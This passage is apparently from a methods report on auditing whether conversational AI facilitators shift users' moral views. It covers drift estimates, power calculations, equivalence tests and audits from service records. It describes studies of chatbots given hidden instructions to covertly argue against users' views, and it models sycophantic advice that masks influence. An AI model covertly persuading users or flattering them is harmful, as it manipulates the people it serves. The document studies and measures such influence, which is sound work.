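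Choi and colleagues also calculated how far each person moved toward the recommendation they saw. The 81% who revised moved about half of the way on average (0.51), and the average falls to 0.41 if everyone else is counted as zero. These figures need not match 0.37, because they measure each person's movement as a share of their starting distance from the recommendation instead of comparing the two arms.

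#### Adjusting for first ratings

Comparing average changes is enough to estimate λ, but adjusting second ratings for first ratings is usually more precise. In the pension experiment, the adjustment reduced the standard error from 0.037 to 0.033, about as much as recruiting a quarter more people would have. Although the adjustment uses the noisy first rating, it does not bring back the problem with the slope. Chiolero and colleagues point out that how change depends on the starting value is a different question from how another factor affects change, given the starting value. The adjustment addresses the second question, with the assigned facilitator as the factor.

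This depends on random assignment. Suppose users choose their facilitator, and those who pick A already rate the family statement 20 points higher than those who pick B. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.66 within each group, adjusting for first ratings removes only 13.2 of the 20 points, and the remaining 6.8 look like drift. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* found the same kind of false effect in simulations of latent change score models, which estimate change in an underlying trait rather than in raw scores. Measuring the trait more reliably might not solve the problem.

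#### Combining several statements

The result for a single statement is weak evidence about the facilitators, because something about the statement's subject might explain it. The table shows possible results for the service's six contrast items. A's default is higher than B's on three and lower on the other three.

| Contrast item | A's default minus B's | A's average change minus B's | Difference predicted if λ = 0.05 |
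|---|---|---|---|
| Family statement | 60 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Statement 2 | 40 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Statement 3 | 30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Statement 4 | −50 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Statement 5 | −40 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Statement 6 | −30 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The best-fitting λ is the slope of a line through the origin:

λ = sum of (default gap × difference in change) / sum of (default gap)²

This is 555 / 11,100 = 0.05. Statements with wide gaps count for more, because the same λ produces a larger difference on them.

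The precision of the estimate depends on whether the auditor wants to draw conclusions about these six statements or about statements in general. If users' changes have a standard deviation of 16.5 points, each difference in the table has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If only these six statements matter and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for λ is about 0.036 to 0.064. But the family statement is 3 points above its prediction, far more than noise among users would explain. The facilitators' influence evidently varies from statement to statement, so six other statements might have given a different estimate.

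To generalize to other moral questions of this kind, the auditor should treat the statements as a sample too. The standard error then comes from how much the six differences scatter around their predictions, and the interval widens to between 0.004 and 0.096. Without the family statement, λ falls to 0.026. The auditor should report the wider interval and the estimates with each statement left out in turn.

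Mixed-effects regression can analyze users and statements together, estimating an average λ while letting individual users and statements differ from it. In *Mixed-effects regression*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) propose this method for studies of advice, where it avoids the unstable ratios, and suggest that it could also help with research on attitude change.

The service can run two further checks on data it already has. The first uses the four statements where the defaults are about the same. A's and B's users should change by about the same amount on these, and if they don't, something other than the recorded defaults is probably affecting them. The second fits the line without forcing it through the origin, which shows whether A simply makes users agree more with everything. In the example, this barely changes λ, because A's default is to agree with half the statements.

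Errors in the measured defaults usually make λ look smaller than it is. In the example, an error with a standard deviation of 10 points in each gap would shrink the estimate by about 5%. The gaps are also likely to be overstated if the auditor picks the contrast items that showed the widest gaps, since some of those will be wide partly by chance. Measuring the defaults again after choosing the items reduces this bias.

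#### Testing against chance by reshuffling

The auditor can test whether A's and B's users differ at all without assuming that ratings follow a normal distribution. To do this, the auditor randomly shuffles the A and B labels among users thousands of times and recalculates λ each time. If only 1% of the relabelled datasets give a λ at least as large as the original, the one-sided p-value is about 0.01. All of a user's ratings must keep the same label so that the test accounts for the similarity between one person's answers.

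A stricter version of the test treats the statements, rather than the users, as the sample. If A's and B's defaults had nothing to do with the changes, each difference in the table would be equally likely to be positive or negative. There are 64 ways to assign signs to the six gaps, and 4 of them give a λ of at least 0.05, for a one-sided p-value of 0.06. With only six statements, the data from 2,000 users provide strong evidence about those statements but only modest evidence about others.

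Tests that ignore direction are less useful because they spread their power over every possible pattern of differences, including many that no auditor would predict. Hewitt and colleagues, for example, used a multivariate analysis of variance on each of 12 discussion topics to look for any difference in how their six models affected people's beliefs.

#### How large λ might be

Studies of explicit advice suggest a rough upper range for how far users might move toward the model's defaults. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way to the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These people usually had a definite answer to move toward, whereas a facilitator mostly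 asks questions.

A conversation with a model that argues for a position probably has a smaller λ. In the experiment on feminism by Frantzi and colleagues, users of the two steered models ended up 1.34 points apart on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjustment for their first ratings. If the two models held positions at the ends of the scale, λ would be 1.34/10, or about 0.13. If their positions were milder, λ would be higher. Ordinary model behaviour seems to produce shifts of 2 to 3 points out of 100. If the default were 30 to 50 points from users' average view, those shifts would correspond to a λ of 0.04 to 0.10.

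Different patterns of revision can produce the same λ. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a warning by Soll and Larrick that an average weight of advice may hide a mixture of strategies. A λ of 0.05 could mean that all 1,000 of A's users moved a twentieth of the way to its default, or that 50 of them adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. The auditor can look for the second pattern by comparing the full distributions of final ratings. If some users adopt the default outright, A's arm should have an unusual cluster of ratings near 80.

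### Checking whose position users moved toward

Psychologists faced a similar problem decades ago, when they investigated whether psychotherapy patients come to share their therapist's values. David Rosenthal published an early study of patients' moral values in 1955. Melnick's review of this research, *Patient Therapist Identification in Relation to Both Patient and Therapist Variables* (1970), reports that most studies found patients became more like their therapists during treatment. Eight studies also compared the increase in similarity with patients' progress, and six of them found that greater increases accompanied greater progress. A 1996 review, *Values in Psychotherapy*, associates good outcomes with patients and therapists having similar but not identical values.

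The measures of convergence had several weaknesses. In some studies, patients and therapists filled in the same questionnaire. In others, patients described both themselves and their therapist, so they could seem to converge by changing their opinion of the therapist. Ewing found in 1954 that improved clients' final descriptions of themselves were closer to their final descriptions of the therapist than to their earlier ones. The clients may have become more like the therapist, or they may have come to see the therapist as more like them. Asking users what A believes would create the same ambiguity in an audit, which is one reason to measure the defaults directly from the facilitator.

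Recovery could also produce convergence. In a 1961 study, Farson had clients and therapists sort 100 statements by how well each one described them, and many of the statements concerned psychological adjustment. Melnick notes that clients who recovered would have become more similar to any well-adjusted person, including their therapist. Farson tried to allow for this by subtracting each client's average similarity to the other therapists from their similarity to their own therapist. By the end of therapy, clients had become significantly more like therapists, but no more like their own therapist than like the others.

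Melnick argues that the subtraction removed too much. Farson's therapists were client-centred, and two other studies had found that such therapists sorted the statements in very similar ways, even when the items about adjustment were left out. If every therapist in a clinic passes on the same value, each client moves equally toward all of them, and the subtraction hides the influence. Welkowitz, Cohen and Ortmeyer used the same control in 1967 and found that improved patients resembled their own therapists more than randomly chosen ones. This is better evidence of influence by the particular therapist, unless the pairs were already more alike at the start or patients who disagreed with their therapist tended to leave.

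Melnick's own study covered 18 patients who had all stayed for at least 12 sessions, so it excluded anyone who gave up earlier. Patients who came to see themselves as more like their therapist also improved more on the ten scales of a personality test taken together. The link was significant for only two of the individual scales, which were the best measures of general maladjustment. The correlation cannot show whether growing similarity helped patients recover or recovery made them more similar.

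The auditor can turn Farson's control into a permutation test by swapping in other models' defaults. Suppose the auditor measures the defaults of 19 other models on the six contrast items, then repeats the calculation with each model in A's place, keeping the users' ratings the same. If users moved toward A's positions in particular, A's defaults should fit their changes better than most of the other models' defaults do. If A's defaults were no more likely than any other model's to fit best, they would rank first out of 20 only 5% of the time.

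The comparison should use how well the defaults fit, because λ also depends on the size of the gaps. A suitable measure is:

fit = sum of (gap × difference) / √(sum of gap² × sum of difference²)

The fit runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0.78 for A in the example. Suppose another model's defaults differ from B's by 50, 10, 40, −20, −10 and −45 points. Using that model in place of A also gives a λ of 0.05, but the fit is only 0.61.

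Melnick's objection applies to this test too. Commercial models often share leanings, and if most of the 19 models share A's defaults, many of them will fit nearly as well as A. A low rank would then show that the movement was not specific to A, but A could still have caused it. Such a result is easier to interpret if the auditor records in advance how strongly the models' defaults correlate. The comparison with B is more informative because the auditor chose statements on which A and B disagree.

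The pension experiment shows why swapping is necessary. Choi and colleagues treated the 11 allocations as coordinates and measured the distance between each participant's portfolio and the recommendation. The average distance to the recommendation people saw fell from 0.52 to 0.41. But the distance to the recommendation they did not see also fell, by 0.03, because the two recommendations lay in similar directions from most people's starting portfolios. So only about 0.08 of the 0.11 fall was specific to the advice they received.

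### Opposite movements that cancel

An average can be close to zero because nobody moved or because people moved in opposite directions. In the simplest case, movements cancel because the auditor forgets to account for which way each facilitator leans on each item. If the auditor averages the raw differences for the five contrast items other than the family statement, the scores of A's users appear to fall by 0.1 points relative to those of B's users. If the auditor counts movement toward A's default as positive, the same data show an average movement of 0.9 points toward that default.

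The direction can also vary between users. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the chatbot pushed some ratings down and others up. The average change was a rise of 0.43 points, but the average movement in the intended direction was 0.82 points.

In an audit, this happens when a default lies in the middle of users' views. Suppose A's default on some statement is 50, half its users start at 30 and half at 70, and λ is 0.05. The first group rises by 1 point and the second falls by 1, so A's average matches the control arm's. If B's default is 20, B's users fall by an average of 1.5 points, so comparing A with B still reveals the influence. If B's default is also 50, the auditor has to compare A with the control arm separately for users who start low and users who start high. Frantzi and colleagues allowed for this difference by letting each conversation's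 effect depend on people's first rating. They found that the "not far enough" version had strong effects even among people who initially disagreed with it.

The spread of ratings is a less sensitive measure of such movement. With a reliability of 0.66, a λ of 0.05 would reduce the standard deviation of final ratings only from 20 to about 19.3. With 1,000 users per arm, that reduction is about one standard error of the difference between the arms' standard deviations.

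Sycophancy can hide even this narrowing. Conlon and Schwardmann model two people with opposite leanings who receive advice based on the same evidence. Each person gives the advice weight w and corrects for as much flattery as they expect. If the advice is exactly as sycophantic as they expect, the gap between them shrinks on average by w times its original size. If unexpected flattery shifts the advice toward what each person already thinks, each point of that shift adds 2w to the gap.

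Suppose w is 0.05 and two users start at 30 and 70. Moving toward the same advice would bring them 2 points closer together. If the facilitator also shifts its advice toward each user's own side by 20 points more than they expect, that pushes them back apart by 2 points. Their average and the gap between them would look the same as if the facilitator had no influence. The auditor could still detect this sycophancy in sessions with simulated users who hold opposite views.

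## How many users and items an audit needs

The number of users an audit needs depends mainly on the size of the drift, and halving the drift quadruples that number. If a session closes only a twentieth of the gap between users' views and the facilitator's default, an audit with a few hundred users will probably miss the drift.

Suppose the auditor compares two arms of equal size with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. This chance is the test's *power*. The number of users in each arm should then be:

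n = 15.7 × (1 − ρ²) / d²

Here d is the difference between the arms in standard deviation units, and ρ is the correlation between users' ratings before and after the session. The constant 15.7 is 2 × 2.8². The 2.8 is the same multiple of the standard error as in the minimum detectable drift, and the factor of 2 is there because both arms have noise.

The factor 1 − ρ² reflects the gain from measuring users beforehand. A user's first rating predicts part of the second, and Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007) showed in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* that adjusting for the first rating multiplies both the variance and the required sample size by 1 − ρ². In their simulations, the formula was accurate for arms of 25 people or more, and adding one person per arm corrected it for smaller arms.

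The table applies the formula to four effects. The largest is the difference that Lyu and colleagues found between users of two chatbots with opposed moral instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured two of the others, 0.36 and 0.034, in one field experiment. The fourth, 0.10, is slightly below the effect that Frantzi and colleagues found for a model with no assigned position.

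| Effect (d) | Source of the effect | Users per arm, ρ = 0 | Users per arm, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Two chatbots with opposed moral theories | 20 | 7 |
| 0.36 | One openly persuasive conversation | 122 | 44 |
| 0.10 | A model's ordinary behaviour, roughly | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of covert argument | 13,600 | 4,900 |

To use the formula for drift, the auditor must convert λ, the share of the gap closed, into d. If λ is 0.05 and the defaults of A and B are 40 points apart, their users will end up 2 points apart. With a standard deviation of 25 points, d is 2/25 = 0.08, and the auditor needs about 2,450 users per arm without first ratings, or 880 if ρ is 0.8. With the standard deviation of 20 used in earlier examples, d would be 0.10.

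Comparing one facilitator with the control arm takes more users than comparing A with B. Suppose the defaults are 70 and 30 and users average 50. Each facilitator pulls its users only 1 point away from the control arm, so d falls to 0.04 and the required number rises to about 9,800 per arm, or 3,500 with ρ at 0.8. An audit can therefore have enough users to show that A and B differ but too few to show which of them causes the difference.

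### What correlation to assume

A ρ of 0.8 is optimistic for a single moral statement. The retest correlation of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found over a week would raise the required 880 users per arm to about 1,380. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, found a lower average of 0.50 across 464 correlations between patients' answers before and after treatment in 20 trials. The correlations declined slightly as the interval between measurements grew. Health changes for many reasons that moral views do not, so moral ratings may well be steadier than this. But an auditor who plans for 0.8 and recruits 880 users per arm will have only about 49% power if the correlation turns out to be 0.5.

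Averaging several questions usually makes ratings steadier, so an audit can need far fewer users. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) reports that in a study of door-to-door canvassing on abortion, single questions had an average correlation of 0.5 between surveys, while an index of several questions reached 0.9. The index cuts the share of variance that the earlier survey leaves unexplained from 75% to 19%, so the same precision takes about a quarter as many people.

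If the auditor subtracts the first rating from the second instead of adjusting for it statistically, 2 − 2ρ replaces 1 − ρ² in the formula. When the correlation ρ is 0.8, the difference is small (0.40 against 0.36). At 0.5, subtracting is no more precise than ignoring the first rating, and below 0.5 it is less precise.

If nobody knows ρ in advance, the auditor can estimate it partway through from the pooled ratings of all arms, without looking at who was in which arm, and adjust the recruitment target. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (2025) describes a way to do this without raising the risk of a false positive or requiring normally distributed ratings. Applied to an HIV trial, the method cut the required sample by up to a third compared with an analysis that ignored the first measurements.

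### An eight-week experiment in ordinary use

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best guide so far to how much a chatbot changes people's views when they use it for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot platform with the main features of the commercial ones and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three arms for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026.

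In the covert arm of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. The other two arms used the same chatbot without the instruction. During the final survey, people in one of these two arms also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

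Eight weeks of covert argument moved people 0.034 standard deviations toward the chatbot's side (95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41). The effects on the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Four in ten people in the covert arm never encountered the argument, even though participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested economic topics on the home page in all three arms, and the share rose to 60% by the end.

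Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Assignment to the covert arm raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations per person reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention evidently persuades people only weakly. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation.

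People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the topic later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as people whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views did not shift detectably more. This is only weak evidence that repetition makes no difference, because the uncertainty in the comparison was nearly as large as the whole effect.

#### What the experiment could detect

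The standard error of the main estimate was 0.018. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives 0.05, the smallest effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting in a two-sided test. For a true effect of 0.034, the chance was slightly under half. Velez and colleagues had preregistered a one-sided test, which raised that chance to about 60%. The p-value from that test was 0.025. They would have needed about 2.2 times as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 in a two-sided test.

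Even this precision took planning. The main comparison was between 1,154 people in the covert arm and 1,412 in the other two, which would ordinarily give a standard error of about 0.04. The researchers more than halved that, mainly by adjusting for six earlier measurements of each person's view of basic income. The reduction corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.9.

#### From basic income to moral reflection

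The result probably carries over fairly well to a general-purpose assistant. A model's lean on a question cannot much influence a user who never raises it, and contested moral questions rarely come up in ordinary use. On the researchers' platform, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, 0.3% about immigration, and 1.8% about economic problems.

Every session on the fictional service, by contrast, contains a moral question, because users come to discuss them. A pilot on the same platform is a closer comparison. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot, randomly assigning them to one that argued that social media is good for mental health or one that gave a balanced account. The two groups' views differed by 0.17 standard deviations in that week's survey. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and 0.03 and no longer significant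 nine weeks after the researchers removed the chatbots' instructions.

The chatbot in the pilot was instructed to argue for one side and not to volunteer the other side's case, so an ordinary facilitator would presumably have a smaller effect in a conversation of the same length. Guided reflection may last longer, though, and its users come prepared to reconsider their views. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm opinions about it, and a conviction about duties to one's family may be harder to change. An effect of about 0.10 right after the session seems a reasonable basis for planning, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

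An auditor interested in lasting drift should plan for a smaller effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on people's political views remained a month later. If an effect of 0.10 fades to 0.04, an audit needs more than six times as many users to detect it.

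### What inflates the sample

The formula assumes that everyone in an arm receives the treatment and returns to answer one question. Real audits don't meet these assumptions, so they may need several times as many users.

#### Users who never reach the topic

If only a share of the users in an arm discuss the topic, the average effect is multiplied by that share, and the required number of users is multiplied by one over the share squared. When assignment reaches 51% of users, as in the basic income experiment, the required number is multiplied by 1/0.51², or about 3.8. Broockman and colleagues give an example from canvassing. If an argument at the door changes support by 5 percentage points but canvassers reach only 20% of the people on their list, the difference between the arms is 1 point. Detecting it takes about 80,000 survey responses, compared with 3,200 if they reached everyone.

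Dividing the estimate by the share reached does not restore the lost power. In the basic income experiment, this division raised the estimated effect from 0.034 to 0.068, but it also raised the standard error from 0.018 to 0.035, so the evidence was no stronger.

A better remedy is to find out who in the control arm would have been reached. Canvassers can visit control households too and talk about something unrelated, such as recycling. The researchers then compare only the people who opened the door, and the number of households they have to assign grows by a factor of 1/0.51, or about 2, instead of 3.8. For a general-purpose assistant, the equivalent is to assign a facilitator only when a user raises a moral question, so that both arms consist entirely of people who raised one. The service may have to wait a long time for enough of these users, but it does not have to survey everyone else.

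#### Several answers per person

The six contrast items give the auditor six answers per user, but they are not worth six users. Someone who becomes more sympathetic to strangers on one statement may do so on others. The *design effect*, a term that *Scalable protocols offer efficient design for field experiments* credits to the survey researcher Leslie Kish, is the factor by which the number of answers must grow to allow for this:

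design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between one person's answers, after adjusting for their first ratings. With six answers and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2, so 6,000 answers from 1,000 users carry as much information as 3,000 answers from 3,000 different people. An auditor who treats all 6,000 as independent reports a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.4.

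Asking six questions instead of one still reduces the required number of users to 2/6, or a third. Each further question helps less, and with a correlation of 0.2 the number can never fall below a fifth of what a single question would require. An auditor who averages the answers into one score can instead put that score's standard deviation and ρ into the formula, but dividing by three as well would count the same gain twice.

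#### Users who do not return

In the basic income experiment, 81% of each arm completed the final survey, so the researchers had to recruit about 1.23 people (1/0.81) for every final response they needed. Hackenburg and colleagues lost only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants after assignment, but found some signs that the losses depended on the condition. Their main results held when they assumed the missing participants had not changed position.

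A facilitator that pushes its views may also drive people away. Participants in the covert arm of the basic income experiment were somewhat more likely to see the chatbot as biased and less willing to continue using it. They completed the final survey as often as the others, but the survey paid $10. A service that doesn't pay its users could lose more of them from one arm than from another.

#### A budget for the example service

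The table combines these adjustments for the comparison of A with B. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the average effect is 0.08 among users who have a session, the correlation between first and final ratings is 0.66, and a quarter of users never open their session.

| Adjustment | Calculation | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| One statement, everyone takes part | 15.7 × (1 − 0.66²) / 0.08² | 1,380 |
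| A quarter never open their session | divide by 0.75² | 2,460 |
| 81% give final ratings | divide by 0.81 | 3,040 |
| Six statements, with a correlation of 0.2 | multiply by 2/6 | 1,010 |

The service's 1,000 users per arm are therefore about enough to detect the immediate effect averaged over these six statements. If only 40% of the effect lasts until the later survey, detecting it then would require about 6,300 users per arm by the same calculation.

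### Few statements and few models

This budget covers only the six statements in the audit. For conclusions about moral questions in general, the number of statements soon matters more than the number of users. In the earlier example, treating the six contrast items as a sample of possible statements gave an interval for λ of 0.004 to 0.096. An unlimited number of users would narrow it only to about 0.008 to 0.092, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between statements.

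Spreading the same number of ratings over more contrast items works much better. Suppose the service writes 24 items and each user rates six of them, chosen at random. If the new items vary as much as the old ones, the interval narrows to about 0.028 to 0.072. The auditor has to measure the facilitators' defaults on all 24 items, but that costs much less than recruiting users.

Hackenburg and colleagues took this approach furthest, with three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. A sample this large let them detect very small effects. For example, giving a model information about the user made it 0.43 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64). If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, that effect would be less than 0.02 standard deviations, and a simple two-arm comparison would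 need about 19,000 people per arm to detect it, even with a ρ of 0.8.

When an experiment covers only a few issues, the analysis should show how much the result depends on each one. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which tested whether chatbots could get people to sign petitions, included a random intercept for each issue and repeated the analysis with each issue left out. A random intercept accounts for some petitions being more popular than others, but not for persuasion working better on some than on others, so an auditor should also let the effect itself vary between statements.

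The same reasoning applies to models. In the third of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points, while a version from August 2024 moved them by 8.6, although the two are thought to be the same size. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 fell in between, at 10.5 and 9.1. If we treat these four as a sample of similar models, the interval for the average effect is 7.7 to 12.3 points, even with nearly 20,000 participants. An audit of A and B can measure those two models very precisely but reveals little about other models or the next version of A.

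### Why small studies that find an effect overstate it

Suppose the true effect is 0.08 and the auditor has 100 users per arm, with a ρ of 0.8 and one statement. The standard error is 0.085, so an estimate has to exceed 0.166 to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction is therefore at least twice the true effect. About 16% of audits would produce such a result, and their estimates would average about 0.21. A reader who saw only those audits would conclude that drift is more than two and a half times as large as it is.

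Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured this exaggeration in simulated trials with a true effect of 0.5.

| Power | Average significant estimate, as a multiple of the true effect | Significant estimates in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.86 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 2.12 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.41 | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 1.13 | 0% |

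The noise that pushes a small study's estimate past the significance threshold also inflates that estimate. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a known fallacy to conclude that an effect must be strong if even a small study could find it.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports effects of 0.735 to 1.576, but these may be overestimates because its 53 participants were enough to detect only large effects. The true effects may still be large, since that chatbot was trying to persuade. But an auditor who planned around those figures would probably recruit far too few users.

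The bias comes from selecting results by their significance. An auditor can avoid it, even with a small sample, by registering the analysis in advance and publishing the estimate whatever the result. The estimate will be imprecise but not too high on average, and others can combine it with estimates from similar audits.

### Reporting a null result as a bound

If A's and B's users do not differ significantly, the auditor can report a bound on the drift, as with a small difference between the facilitators' defaults. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero. The auditor can, however, test whether any drift is too small to matter.

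*Equivalence tests* do this formally. The auditor first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.08 standard deviations in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends then running two tests, one for whether the effect is below 0.08 and one for whether it is above −0.08. Both are significant at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between the two bounds.

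Suppose the service finds a difference of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03. The 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, within the bounds. With a standard deviation of 25 points and defaults 40 points apart, the upper end corresponds to a λ of about 0.04. The auditor can report that a session probably closes less than 5% of the gap.

For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. That bound would be too loose for an audit of moral reflection, because the expected drift is about that size or smaller.

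Ruling out an effect takes slightly more users than detecting one. If the true difference is zero, an audit needs 17.1 × (1 − ρ²) / d² users per arm to have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, where d is now the bound. With a bound of 0.08 and a ρ of 0.8, that is about 960 users per arm, compared with about 880 to detect an effect of the same size.

Choosing the bound is the hard part because moral views have no benchmark like the one in back pain research, where doctors can use the change at which patients say they feel slightly better, about 9 points out of 100. A shift in moral views too small for any user to notice could still matter across a large population. If ratings follow a normal distribution centred on the midpoint of the scale, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations moves about 3% of users from one side to the other, or about 32,000 people in a service with a million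 users. The auditor should settle the bound before seeing the results, preferably with people outside the company, because the company has an interest in a wide bound.

A result can also be statistically significant and smaller than the bound, as *That’s just like, your opinion, man* explains. The covert arm of the basic income experiment comes close to this. Its 90% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.064, so it excludes both zero and any effect of 0.08 or more. With a bound of 0.05, the experiment would have been inconclusive.

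### Looking at the results more than once

All these calculations assume that the auditor tests the results once, at the end. A service that monitors drift continuously will test more often, and each test is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. Even with no drift, an auditor who runs an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points as the data accumulate has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. With weekly tests over a year, the chance is about 32%.

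If the auditor needs only a few looks, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% among them. Four quarterly looks at 1.25% each keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%. The audit then needs about 42% more users to have the same power at the last look, although it may be able to stop at the first look if the effect is large.

Companies that test changes to their websites face the same problem, because managers watch the results as they come in. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values that remain valid whenever someone decides to stop the test. The corresponding intervals form a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at one planned look, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing it at every look. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha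 and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built such intervals into a commercial product and checked them on thousands of real experiments.

A confidence sequence also gives the auditor two reasons to stop, which *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) sets out. The interval may exclude zero, which indicates drift, or it may become so narrow around zero that any remaining effect would be too small to matter. However, the intervals are wider than ordinary ones. Those of one common type are at least 1.5 times as wide for the same data, so reaching a given width takes about 2.4 times as many users.

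Neither correction helps if the facilitator changes while the audit is running. When the provider updates the model behind A, the auditor should measure the new version's defaults and start a new sequence, because an average over the old and new versions may describe neither. Each new sequence has its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so a service that expects four updates a year and wants to keep the yearly risk at 5% should allow about 1% for each of the five versions.

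## Auditing a service already in use from its records

A service may hold years of conversations without ever having surveyed its users or randomly assigned them to facilitators. An auditor can still learn something about drift from these records, because each new version of a model is in effect a new facilitator. If the old version of A favours 80 on the family statement and the new version favours 60, users before and after the change have different defaults to move toward. How much the auditor can conclude depends on how the company introduced the new version. The table is ordered from the strongest basis for an audit to the weakest.

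| What happened | What the auditor has to assume | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen users got the new version first | The groups differ only by chance, and their views show up in the records equally often | The order was not really random, or one version drives some users away |
| Everyone got the new version on one date | Nothing else that affects users changed abruptly at that time | News, a redesigned interface, or users who switch models because of the release |
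| Users' messages changed gradually over months | The users, their topics and the world would otherwise have stayed the same | Newcomers, departures, new uses for the service, or shifts in public opinion |

### A new version that only some users received

Companies often test a new version on a random share of their users before releasing it to everyone. If the records show who got which version, the auditor can compare the two groups as in any randomized experiment, even though nobody had moral views in mind when planning the test.

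Outside events then affect both groups equally, as they do with a control arm. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) tested a new method on a live design platform, which replaced its underlying model during the test. In the control group, the server error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, and the share of tasks finished within a minute rose from 47% to 53%. These changes were much larger than the effects of the new method. The researchers could separate the two only because the control group ran at the same time.

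The auditor needs to know how the company chose who got the new version. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), which tested versions of a software agent on a live service, randomized conversations instead of users. This works for comparing how people rate conversations, but it would hide most drift because the same person talks with both versions. A staged release may not be random at all, for instance if paying customers get the new version first. Outsiders often lack these details. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) lacked information on how the platform's test period differed from the full launch, so it could not interpret changes between the two.

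Records also show a user's view only when the user brings up the subject. If the new version irritates people who put family first, some of them will stop discussing family with it, and the average view among those who continue will shift. The auditor can check whether users of each version raise the subject equally often. A better solution is to send a short survey to a random sample of each group. Because the company assigned users to versions at random, even a survey written later gives a fair comparison, as long as both groups answer at similar rates and the company has not yet moved everyone to the same version.

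The differences will be small. With defaults 20 points apart and a λ of 0.05, the groups would differ by 1 point. This is the same difference as between one facilitator's users and the control arm in the earlier calculation, so the auditor again needs about 9,800 users per group. A large service may have that many users who raise contested moral questions, even though such questions are a small part of ordinary use.

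### A change of version for everyone at once

When a company replaces a model for everybody on one day, the auditor has no control group and has to compare users' messages before and after that date. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) did this for posts in a Reddit community about romantic relationships with AI, around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It estimated the immediate jump in sentiment and topics separately from any later change in trend. Drift among regular users would mostly appear as a change in trend, because each session moves them only slightly. An immediate jump is more likely to come from something else, such as complaints about the new version.

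#### Lost diversity in WildChat

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feedback loop narrows people's thinking. In this loop, models learn people's views from what they write, repeat those views back to them, and then learn from the result. If so, the variety of ideas in users' messages should fall faster each time a version trained on newer human data arrives. The researchers looked for these changes of trend in a year of real conversations from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated.

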